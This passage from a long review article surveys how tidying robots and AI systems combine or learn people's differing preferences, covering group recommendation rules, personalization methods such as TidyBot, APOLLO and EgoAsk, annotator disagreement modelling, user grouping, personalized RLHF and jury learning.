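The average rule picks E or F. The least-misery rule compares the lowest ratings and picks F. The most-pleasure rule compares the highest ratings and picks A or E, so it may choose a clip that one viewer hates. Masthoff points out that someone with unusual tastes may always lose out under the average rule. Under least misery, one person can stop the group from ever seeing something everyone else loves. If Ana accepts at most two items left out in the living room and Chloe wants at least four, least misery would leave three out.

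When Masthoff asked 39 students to choose clips for the imaginary viewers, they used strategies such as the average and least misery, and cared about fairness and sparing individuals from misery. In a second experiment, people judged how satisfied they would be with sequences of clips. They cared more than Masthoff expected about each viewer seeing their favourite, even if another viewer disliked it. This may not apply to a shared room, because a bad clip is soon over, while a room that Ana can't stand may stay that way all evening.

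Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, asked 284 people to judge restaurant recommendations for imaginary groups of five. Participants rated from −3 to 3 whether the recommendation was fair, and whether the group would be satisfied with it and agree on it.

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
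| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Language model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the last row, a language model trained on earlier participants' judgements predicted how people would rate each rule's recommendation and chose the most promising one. Its advantage was clearest in groups split into two camps, where people rated its choices as significantly fairer than the average rule's. Across all groups, the differences between rules were small compared with the variation in people's ratings, and only the differences in agreement ratings were statistically significant. The participants were outsiders who didn't have to eat at the restaurants.

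Evidence about how people behave is mixed. *Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender* reports how well each rule described users' ratings in an earlier study. Least misery had the lowest typical error, at 0.92 rating points, compared with 1.04 for the average and 1.77 for most pleasure. But least misery had a larger maximum error than the average rule, and the three rules were about equally good at predicting which items ranked highest.

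If nobody specifies a rule for combining users' preferences, current assistants usually choose one without asking. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In the main test, averaging the ratings favoured a different option from the least-misery rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum rating. In one case, averaging favoured an option rated 1 and 9, while least misery favoured one rated 4 and 4. The models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases where the rules disagreed.

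GPT, Qwen and Claude did not follow the same rule. With randomly generated ratings, GPT's choice matched the average rule 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. With real film ratings, GPT's figure dropped to 55.6% and Claude's to 26.9%. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. Repeating the same prompt changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases. A household that wants its assistant to settle disputes consistently should therefore tell it which rule to use.

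### When averaging is reasonable

Averaging works best when people don't really disagree. If the housemates all have the same limit but their answers are typically off by 1.5 items in either direction, the mean of three independent answers will typically be off by only about 0.9. Likewise, if Ana gives her limit as 1, 2 and 3 on different days, the robot can reasonably use 2.

Even when people's boundaries really differ, the mean can be a fair compromise if they share a criterion, every value in between is usable and small misses don't matter much. Suppose Ana wants the robot to clear away an abandoned cup after 10 minutes, Ben after 20 and Chloe after 45. The mean is 25 minutes, and clearing the cup then is unlikely to upset anyone. If somebody starts exaggerating their preference, the robot can switch to the median, which is 20. If nobody minds having a cup cleared early, it can use the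 minimum, which is 10.

When housemates rank rooms in opposite orders, as Ana and Ben do with Monday's and Tuesday's, they may not share a scale to average on. A soft label would preserve their disagreement, but the robot would still have to choose what to do with the room. Compromise also doesn't work for some limits. If Ana uses a wheelchair and can't get past more than two things on the floor, six are no better for her than eleven, so the robot should keep to her limit whatever the average is.

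## How can a system learn one person's boundary?

Asking Ana to define "tidy" is unlikely to be enough for a robot to learn her limit, since people's definitions barely predicted their own choices in Durstewitz and Buehler's experiment. Most researchers have instead tried to learn a person's standards from examples, such as where they have put things before or how they have labelled other cases.

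### From other people's shelves to a written rule

Early systems used data from many people to predict one person's preferences. In *Robot, Organize My Shelves!* (2015), Abdo and colleagues used collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films, with data from over 1,200 people on which pairs of objects belong together. A new user rates a few pairs, and the system predicts their remaining ratings from patterns in everyone else's. If Ana keeps tea with coffee, and people who do that usually keep flour away from rice, the robot will separate her flour and rice too.

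NeatNet, which Kapelyukh and Johns introduced in *My House, My Rules* (2021), learned from 75 people. It compresses a person's arrangement into a preference vector, a short list of numbers that represents their style, and uses it to predict where they would put other objects. Ana couldn't easily correct such a vector because the numbers have no obvious meaning.

Wu, Antonova and colleagues, in *TidyBot* (2023), replaced the large dataset with a language model. Their robot works in four steps:

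1. The user says where a few objects go. For example, yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet.
2. The language model, a version of GPT-3, summarises these examples as a rule: light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet.
3. The model extracts the categories from the rule, and an image classifier decides which category each object on the floor belongs to.
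4. The model uses the rule to choose a place for the object, and the robot puts it there.

Writing the rule down first makes a large difference. When GPT-3 had the same examples but wrote no summary, it put black socks in the drawer and a white shirt in the closet. It had sorted the clothes by type, which is sensible but isn't how this user sorts them.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios. Each had two to five places, with two example objects and two new objects for each place.

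| What GPT-3 used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The summary also loses some information. Using its own summary, GPT-3 correctly placed only 91.8% of the objects in the original examples, so it would misplace about one in twelve objects whose place the user had already specified. A robot could avoid this by checking the examples before applying the summary.

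On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose correctly for every object the robot located, given the category the classifier reported. The failures came from errors in finding, recognising and handling objects.

These results show that a language model can recover a rule from a few examples when one exists. The users in the 96 scenarios were fictional, and their preferences followed definite rules, such as separating plastic items from metal ones. Forty people later compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method and preferred TidyBot's more often (46.9% against 19.1%, with the rest tied). But they judged which placements fitted the examples in the scenario, not how they would arrange their own things.

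### Real people are less consistent

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people. Each person worked alone in one simulated setting, such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet, and arranged six sets of objects. In a comparison of fridges, real people varied more from one arrangement to the next than invented users who followed rules. For example, someone might put the peanut butter on a different shelf the next day.

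The researchers turned these arrangements into a test called PARSEC. A system sees five of a person's arrangements and a sixth with some or all objects missing. It has to put the missing objects where the person did.

The ContextSortLM system asks a language model to write rules for each of the five arrangements. It then asks the model to merge the rules into one list, which can give an object several acceptable places. Finally, the system checks what is already on the shelves. If Ana has kept cups on two different shelves and tonight's cups are mostly on the upper one, it can put the last cup there too.

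Collin and Ayub built APOLLO, which uses a language model only for difficult objects. It trains a small model for each user and room, which scores every possible place for an object:

score = o · (s + c + αg) + b

Here o and s are lists of numbers learned for the object and the place, and c is the average list for the objects already there. The term g summarises the whole room, α controls how much the rest of the room matters for this place, and b reflects how often the person uses the place in general. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. An object therefore scores highly in places that suit it and that hold the kinds of things this person keeps with it.

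APOLLO converts the scores into probabilities and compares the two most likely places. Suppose it gives the hooks 46% and the cupboard 38% for Ana's mug. The 8-point gap is below the 15-point cut-off that Collin and Ayub used on PARSEC, so APOLLO uses the language model to choose the place. If the probabilities were 70% and 20%, it would use the small model's top choice.

| Method | Information about the user | What it learns | Accuracy on PARSEC |
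|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | past arrangements | which objects go together | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | past arrangements | a preference vector | 0.28 |
| TidyBot variant | one past arrangement | a rule in words | 0.44 |
| ContextSortLM | five past arrangements and the current one | rules that allow several places | 0.59 |
| APOLLO | five past arrangements and the current one | numerical scores, with a language model for doubtful objects | 0.61 |

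TidyBot dropped from 91% to 44% partly because the test gave this variant only one arrangement, chosen at random. The two oldest methods also had far less data than their designers intended. NeatNet, for example, could learn from only a handful of other people in each setting. But even the best systems misplaced about two objects in five.

APOLLO's lead over ContextSortLM is small. Collin and Ayub chose the cut-off by trying several values on predictions they had already made, which may have slightly inflated the result. Their small model alone scored 0.59, the same as ContextSortLM, so the language model added little. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might do better.

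It is also unclear what a good score would be. If Ana would put a jar back on the same shelf only 70% of the time, no system could reliably score much above 0.7. The measure also counts everything on two shelves as misplaced if their contents are swapped, even though Ramachandruni and Chernova found that in a cabinet with identical shelves, people care more about which objects stand together than about which shelf they are on. When 108 other people compared the systems' arrangements with a user's past ones, they judged ContextSortLM's arrangements a perfect match in 38% to 61% of cases, depending on the furniture.

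In PARSEC, every object has to go somewhere. APOLLO can also leave an object alone, which brings it closer to deciding what counts as clutter. On Collin and Ayub's artificial test set, it correctly left alone 47% of the objects that the user would leave unplaced, compared with 22% for ContextSortLM. It chose the right place for 25% of the objects that did need one, compared with 30% for ContextSortLM, and neither system is accurate enough to be much use in a home.

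### Learning a person's reasons

A robot could also ask people why they put things where they do. Fashae and colleagues got their weights for reach, grouping and the other two considerations from a questionnaire. After arranging a room, participants rated their agreement with twelve statements, three for each consideration. One was about making the most-used items easier to grab. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each consideration and scaled the averages to add up to 1. A planning program then searched for the arrangement with the highest weighted score.

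In a test with four participants and ten objects each, the planner matched nine and eight of the placements made by the two people in the kitchen, but only six and four of those made by the two in the living room.

Fashae and colleagues measured how much participants agreed with each other by dividing the number of placements two people shared by the number of distinct placements in their two arrangements combined. The average was 0.33 for kitchens and 0.22 for living rooms. With ten objects, that means roughly five shared placements in the kitchen and between three and four in the living room. Copying a randomly chosen participant's arrangement would therefore have done about as well as the planner did for one of the living-room participants. The planner did better than that in the kitchen, but two people are too few to show that the method works.

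Some of the planner's mistakes had little to do with anyone's preferences. It put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants, although their weights differed. The fault is probably in how it scores places. The weights have an advantage over a preference vector because Ana can read them and change one that looks wrong.

### When personal information helps

Learning someone's preferences takes effort and may not be worthwhile for every object. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this for robots that look for lost things. They asked 200 people where they keep 15 objects and had them rate how fixed each object's place is, from 1 to 5. Toothbrushes and dish soap had the most fixed places, while phones, water bottles and notebooks moved around most. Participants also took a short personality test, which the researchers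 used to predict where each person would leave things.

Their robot mixes this personal prediction with one based on everybody:

Pr(room) = α × personal prediction + (1 − α) × general prediction

The weight α is 0 for objects with an average rating of 4.3 or more and 1 for those rated 3.8 or less, and it changes steadily in between. For an object rated 4.05, the two predictions count equally.

In simulated homes, personal predictions raised the share of correct first guesses from 47.8% to 61.0% for the most movable objects. For the most fixed ones, the share hardly changed (78.4% against 78.0%). But a language model generated the simulated residents' behaviour from their personality scores, so the scores were bound to predict some of it.

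The results with people were weaker. Participants compared personal and general predictions without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personal one 28.4% of the time for fixed objects and 36.3% for movable ones. Personal information helped more with movable objects, but people usually preferred the general prediction for both kinds. The mixing rule also added little in the simulation, where it reduced search effort by 7.8%, compared with 7.3% for always using the personal prediction.

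A personality test may be a poor way to learn where someone leaves their phone, and observing where they left it a few times could work better. Even so, a tidying robot could put Ana's toothbrush in the bathroom without asking, and ask only about her notebook.

### Asking while the cup is in her hand

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks such questions during everyday activities. The user wears smart glasses with a camera that shows the system what they are handling. The system lists household tasks the robot might later do with that object, works out which personal facts would affect them, and removes the facts it already has. It then scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 on both relevance to the current activity and usefulness, and multiplies the two scores, so a question that scores 0 on either is not worth asking. If Ana is drinking from a cup, the system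 might ask what she usually drinks from it. It stores her answer under her name, along with qualifications such as "only" or "usually".

Eighteen people tried the glasses in a laboratory furnished like a home. They tidied five objects in each of three rounds. In one round they told the robot whatever they thought it should know, in another they answered its questions after tidying, and in the third they answered its questions while tidying.

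| Rating from 1 to 7 | Teaching unprompted | Questions afterwards | Questions while tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to think back to what they had done | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Eleven participants liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to teach unprompted. There was only tentative evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, and overall workload was about the same in all three rounds. One participant said they would not have thought to mention what they use a laptop for or where they usually keep it. A robot that waits for users to volunteer information could miss a lot.

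Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the system's records were accurate or complete, and the participants were imagining that the laboratory was their home and the objects were theirs. The study therefore shows that many people find such questions acceptable, but not that the answers would let a robot tidy to their standards. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what the answer was. The researchers recommend repeating the stored fact to the user, which would at least give Ana a chance to correct it.

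### Predicting one annotator's labels

For text, researchers can test personal predictions on much more data, because many datasets record who gave each label. One approach gives every annotator a separate output, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). A shared network converts a comment into a list of numbers, h, and each annotator has their own final calculation:

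Pr(Ana says "offensive") = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The number b controls how readily Ana says yes, so two people who differ only in b have different thresholds. The weights w control which features of the comment matter to her, so people with different weights can have different criteria. The classifier that averaged its 106 individual outputs on HateXplain had a similar design. The drawback of this design is that w may contain hundreds of numbers, so Ana has to label many comments before the system can estimate them well.

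Annotator embeddings reduce the number of values to learn. All annotators share one output, but the network also receives a short list of numbers, or a special marker, that identifies the person. During training, people who label alike can end up with similar numbers, so one person's labels can improve predictions for another.

A third approach puts a person's past labels in a language model's prompt and asks the model to label new items the same way. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3. They first trained it on more than 40 datasets, many of which contain human disagreement, and then on the dataset of interest, with only one person's labels in each prompt. To predict a new label, they gave the model the task, demographic details such as the person's age and gender, and as many of the person's past labels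 as would fit. The average number of past labels was between 16 and 35, depending on the dataset.

The model gives a probability for every possible label. For ratings, Sorensen and Choi predicted the median, because it has the smallest expected distance from the true answer. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that Ana will rate a comment 1, a 25% chance of a 2 and a 45% chance of a 6. The best prediction is the median, 2, which would be off by 2.1 points on average, compared with 2.5 for 6, the most likely rating.

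Their system came first in LeWiDi-2025, a competition on learning from disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe its four datasets in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Annotators judged whether social media replies were ironic, rated how sarcastic a response was from 1 to 6, rated how closely two questions matched from −5 to 5, and, in VariErr NLI, judged whether one sentence followed from another.

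For irony and inference, the table gives the error rate in predicting individual annotators' labels. For the two rating scales, it gives the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's actual rating, as a share of the scale. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Dataset | Annotators | Always the most common label | Opt-ICL, one past label | Opt-ICL, many past labels | Best system |
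|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Matching questions | 4 | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The simplest baseline always gives the most common label in the training data. A system can beat it just by reading the text, so a large improvement doesn't prove that the system has learned anything about individuals. Comparing results from one past label with results from many is more informative. More labels from the same person reduced the errors on all four datasets, most of all for matching questions. An even better test would replace Ana's past labels with Ben's and check whether the predictions for Ana got worse.

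Personal details helped Opt-ICL little. Removing them raised its error rate for irony only from 0.289 to 0.295 and made no significant difference on the other datasets. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful in a smaller model, so such details may help a system that can't make good use of past labels. This suggests that an assistant would learn more from twenty of Ana's judgements than from her age and gender.

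The results vary greatly between datasets. On the irony dataset, the winner was wrong about 29% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Predictions were most accurate on the two datasets with only four annotators, each of whom had supplied roughly 350 to 400 training labels. The three leading systems on those two datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. A model called twinhter, built on the older BERT, beat the language models on both, though each test had only 50 items.

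The evidence on annotator embeddings is mixed. In one competition, a team that added special markers for annotators scored 0.291 on sarcasm, worse than always giving the most common rating. Another team reported that simple markers made its predictions more stable. The systems differed in many other ways, so these results don't show which approach is better in general.

Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well a system would do for a housemate who has just moved in. A system given past labels in its prompt could start using the newcomer's examples without further training, but someone would still need to test how many it needs.

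### Too few cases near the boundary

Annotators label some cases on each side of the boundary, but in most of the tidying studies, people supplied only finished arrangements. Five photographs of Ana's tidy living room show arrangements she accepts, but not how much messier the room could get before she would call it untidy. A robot can learn from them where her cups go without learning whether it may leave three of them out.

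An answer reveals more about a person's boundary when the case is closer to it. Verheyen and colleagues use a formula for the chance of a yes, *p*. Under this formula, the information that one answer gives about the person's threshold is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the case is at the threshold, 0.105 when it is two units away and about 0.018 when it is four units away. One answer about a room on Ana's boundary therefore gives as much information as about 14 answers about rooms four units from it.

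With n answers at the boundary, the estimate of Ana's threshold will typically be off by about 2/√n units, so 16 answers would reduce the error to half a unit. The robot doesn't know in advance where the boundary is, but it can narrow the range. If Ana accepts one item left out and rejects nine, it should ask about five next. This works only if she judges by the number of items. For Ben, who cares where things lie, the robot needs to compare his answers on pairs of rooms with the same number of items in different places.

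### Habits, standards and changes of mind

People's habits don't always reflect what they want. If Chloe drops her shoes beside the sofa every evening, a robot that learns by watching may conclude that the shoes belong there. That would be the right conclusion for a robot looking for her shoes, the problem Li and colleagues studied. It might be wrong for a tidying robot, since Chloe may leave the shoes there only because she is tired, and be glad to find them in the cupboard.

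The arrangements in PARSEC avoid most of this problem because people made them deliberately. Even so, Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a single stray placement, such as a mug in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM. When Collin and Ayub misplaced two of the ten objects already in a room, ContextSortLM's accuracy fell from 0.243 to 0.229 and APOLLO's from 0.359 to 0.354. These drops are small, but the past arrangements the systems had learned from were still correct, and in a real home those would contain mistakes too.

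A robot can ask questions to distinguish a person's habits from their standards. Hu and colleagues suggest that when an answer is unclear, the robot should check whether it describes one occasion or a lasting habit. The robot could then ask Chloe whether she wants the shoes by the sofa or just leaves them there.

A person's standards also change. Ana may accept more toys on the floor after she has a child, and Ben may stop caring where the remote control is once he can use his phone instead. If the robot gives old and new examples equal weight, it will adapt slowly. If it discards old examples quickly, it will have fewer to learn from and may mistake one untidy week for a new standard. EgoAsk lets users correct what it has stored, but its study lasted a single session. Collin and Ayub leave preferences that change over time to future work.

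### Who left the cup there?

None of the studies from TidyBot onwards tested two residents of one home. Several people arranged each PARSEC fridge, but they worked separately and never had to live with one another's arrangements. Hu and colleagues tested one wearer at a time. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that shared spaces could change where people put things. LeWiDi's annotators judged the same texts, but the systems could make a different prediction for each annotator.

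With two residents, the robot also has to work out whose example it is looking at. Suppose it photographs the kitchen on five evenings. Ana has hung the mugs on the hooks on three of them, and Ben has put them in the cupboard on the other two. ContextSortLM was designed for people with flexible preferences, so it would probably record both places as acceptable, and the robot would then treat Ana and Ben's disagreement as one person's flexibility.

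A camera that identifies people could show who moved a mug, but the last person to touch it may only have been clearing the table. EgoAsk's records are better suited to a shared home because they link each fact to the person it concerns. The robot could store that Ana wants the mugs on the hooks and Ben wants them in the cupboard, if both wear the glasses and answer its questions.

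## Does it help to sort users into groups?

A robot that learns only from Ana has little data until she has answered many questions. An average over all users is based on plenty of data but may not match any one user's boundary. Grouping is a compromise in which people who seem to draw the boundary in roughly the same place share one version of it.

Suppose Ana answers four questions about rooms near her threshold. By the earlier formula, 2/√n, the robot's estimate of her threshold will typically be off by 1 unit. If nine similar people also answer four questions each, the robot can use all 40 answers to estimate the group's average threshold to within about 0.3 units. If members' thresholds typically differ from the group's average by half a unit, the group's estimate will be off by about 0.6 units for Ana. That is better than an estimate from her own answers alone until she has answered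 about eleven questions.

Developers also have practical reasons to use groups. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026), a paper on generating advertising images, calls full personalisation impractical for services with millions of users. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point to the burden of safety checks. US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons, and a manufacturer can check three ways of walking far more easily than a thousand.

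### Grouping people who agree

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators using only their labels:

1. For each pair of annotators, measure how often they gave the same label to the same item, after allowing for chance.
2. Subtract this agreement from 1 to get a distance, and use a standard clustering program to group annotators who are close together.
3. Take the majority label within each group, so that each item has one label per group.
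4. Train a model to predict each group's labels, and combine the predictions by majority vote only at the end.

In the earlier example, Ana and four other annotators labelled ten rooms. Ana agrees with each of the others on seven rooms. Since she calls 20% of the rooms tidy and they call 50% tidy, they would agree on half the rooms by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the distance between Ana and each of the others is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The other four agree with one another on every room, so the distance between them is 0. If set to make two groups, the program would put Ana in a group of her own, whereas Dawid and Skene's method rated her unreliable.

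Kappa doesn't show why two people disagree. Someone who ignored the number of items and judged by where they were placed could also have a kappa of 0.4 with the others. Verheyen and Storms's model is more informative because it separates differences in criteria from differences in threshold.

Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 25 of them, the same few people had labelled every item, so the researchers treated each person as a separate group. They tested clustering only on the other 15, using three groups in 14 datasets and five in one.

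The table gives average macro-F1 scores on those 15 datasets. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. A model trained on majority labels averaged 52.7.

| Design | One output or model per annotator | One per group | Median gain from grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models that vote | 51.8 | 61.4 | 9.8 |
| One model that predicts all the labels together | 54.9 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
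| Shared model with separate final layers | 57.2 | 64.1 | 2.0 |

Grouping did better on 11 of the 15 datasets in each design. Belay and colleagues attribute this to some annotators supplying far more labels than others. For example, one of the 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, which is little to train a model on.

The averages exaggerate the benefit, because some of the competing models had apparently learned almost nothing. On Mozambican Portuguese posts, 66% of which were neutral, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as a program that always answered "neutral". On Igbo hate speech, one of the designs that modelled individuals scored 27.0, again the same as always giving the most common label, while its grouped version scored 87.6. The median gains are a better guide, and for the two stronger designs they are about two points.

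A larger problem is that Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority label of all the annotators. Their results suggest that grouping can help a system predict what most people think, but they don't show whether Ana would accept the predictions made for her group. A majority vote within a group can also override someone's view, just as a vote among all annotators can.

The number of groups is also somewhat arbitrary. Belay and colleagues based it on the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any item, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties. Neither reflects how many different views people hold. Marti and colleagues found at least five clusters for every animal.

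### Grouping users of a robot

Kim and colleagues tested whether groups serve their members. They programmed 30 artificial users to judge clips of simulated walking robots. Each user had its own weights for three qualities, such as steadiness and energy efficiency. All of them called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5, so they differed in their criteria but were equally strict.

Each user labelled only 50 or 100 clips. The program assigned every user to the group whose reward model best explained their labels, retrained each group's reward model, and repeated the two steps. It also gave a small weight to labels from users outside the group, so that the reward model for a group of two or three would not fit their mistakes too closely. Finally, it trained one way of walking for each group.

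With users sorted into three or five groups, the robots satisfied them better on average than robots trained on everyone's labels together or on one user's labels alone. They also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

This is good evidence that grouping can work better than personalisation when each person supplies few examples, at least if people differ in a few weights. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that individual models may do better when data are plentiful. They have not yet tested the method on real people or physical robots.

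### Groups in preference training

Researchers who train language models have tried to learn how users differ without defining groups in advance. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a latent variable, a list of numbers that the system infers from a few of a person's choices. The reward model then uses these numbers when it scores an answer. One of their examples is a robot that puts away dishes in a particular person's kitchen. As with annotator embeddings, similar people should get similar numbers, so groups can emerge. In the paper's tests, this method predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than earlier methods.

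Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the system can stop using the personal numbers. Training penalises numbers far from a standard distribution, and the reward model can often make a fair guess from the text alone, so the easiest solution may be to give everyone the same numbers.

Kim and Kim detect this failure by reversing all of a user's choices. If the system has learned anything about Ana, it should give very different numbers to an imaginary user who always chooses the opposite of what she does. The failed models gave both users the same numbers. Their remedy is to train the system to give such opposites mirrored numbers. The table shows how often their larger model predicted users' choices correctly, where guessing would be right half the time.

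| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Poddar and colleagues' method | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Kim and Kim's method | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, the original method did no better than ignoring personal differences, while the new one did about five points better. The users were simulated, and their choices were based on GPT-4's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

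Even if a system finds the right groups, it may have to give them all the same answer. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model to protect the worst-off group, applying the least-misery rule to groups instead of individuals. The method first finds the groups and learns a reward for each. At every training step, it then checks which group's reward is lowest and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

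Their experiments show why a small group may need protection. They simulated two groups of users with conflicting preferences and trained one reward model on everyone's choices. With equal numbers, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing at random.

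But it is hard to tell which group is worst off. As Poddar and colleagues point out, a choice between two answers gives information only about the difference between their rewards. If a developer added ten points to every reward in one group, the predicted choices would stay the same, but the group would look better off. Which group looks worst off therefore depends on where the developer sets each group's zero. A group with unusually demanding preferences could also make the results worse for everyone else.

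More recent work has mostly tried to serve each group separately. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) trains a reward model for each of three inferred groups, so that a large group can't outweigh a small one. The inferred groups matched the real ones only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper uses the reward models only to score candidate answers, not to train a language model.

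Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with named groups that can overlap. Someone might belong to the sales team, work part-time and be new to the company, yet the assistant can give them only one answer at a time. Treating every combination as a separate group quickly becomes impractical, since ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations. Their method instead learns one policy that accounts for all of a person's memberships. It guarantees that, with enough data, no fixed way of answering would be much more popular than this policy with any of the groups.

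Brodkey and colleagues measure success by distortion, which is the average benefit a group would get from its best fixed option, divided by the benefit it actually gets. With the earlier β at 10, the worst possible distortion approaches 5 for every group, compared with 25 for the Borda count. This limit is no better than the best achievable without groups, and they prove that it can't improve if membership reveals nothing about preferences. But if nearly all of a group's members share a favourite, its distortion can approach 1, so the group gets almost as much benefit as its best fixed option would give.

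In a test with real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with a method that accounted for groups, compared with 1.28 with one that ignored them. But the researchers simulated the comparisons used in training.

### Who chooses the jury?

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses groups to make one decision for everybody. Its example is a filter for toxic comments. A developer fills 12 jury seats by specifying traits, such as six women and six men. A model predicts how individual annotators would rate a comment's toxicity, from 0 to 4. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages. The comment counts as toxic if the result is 1 or more.

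Replacing one juror can change the outcome. Suppose six jurors would rate a comment 1.5 for toxicity and six would rate it 0.4. The average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. Replacing one of the lenient jurors with a strict one raises the average to 1.04, and the comment is classified as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a decision, which shows developers how much the decision depends on the jury they chose.

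Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of them. Most moderators wanted a diverse jury, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. The juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments with more disagreement among annotators. This shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but it doesn't establish that the new decisions were better.

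A jury is still a kind of average, but someone deliberately chooses the weights, which gives that person considerable power. If a manager gives the sales staff ten of the twelve seats on the jury for the team's reply queue, "urgent" will mostly mean what the sales staff mean by it. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could leave out a relevant group, and that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility.

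They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people test alternatives, much as parties in a US trial can challenge the improper removal of a juror. That seems the least a developer should offer, because one developer can choose this jury alone, whereas several parties argue over who sits on a real one. The people affected by the decisions should also have a say in the jury's composition. Using a majority vote also involves a choice about whose views count, but the choice is harder to see because it depends on who happened to label the data.

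### Do demographic groups predict judgements?

Jury learning relies on traits such as race, gender and politics, and researchers disagree about how useful these are. One argument for using them is that members of a group that comments often target may recognise harm that most annotators miss. Fleisig and colleagues took this approach in 2023. But Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which demographic traits did little to improve predictions. Xu and Jurgens also warn of the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

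Gordon and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Using only the comment, their model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding the annotator's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. Demographic groups provided less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from some annotators simply being stricter than others, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator made predictions far more accurate.

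But the standard classifier made larger errors for some groups than for others, averaging 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. A developer who never compared groups would have missed this difference. With information about individual annotators, the average errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

A trait can reflect a real difference between groups and still predict individuals badly. Suppose one group of housemates tolerates 5 items on average and another tolerates 6, while people within each group typically differ from their group's average by 3. Knowing Ana's group would reduce the typical error in guessing her limit only from 3.04 to 3.00.

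Most newer tests have had similar results. Xu and Jurgens report that in a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, models trained with demographic details seemed to learn about particular annotators rather than patterns shared across a group. They also cite 2024 work in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Sorensen and Choi's system also gained little from personal details once it had a person's past labels.

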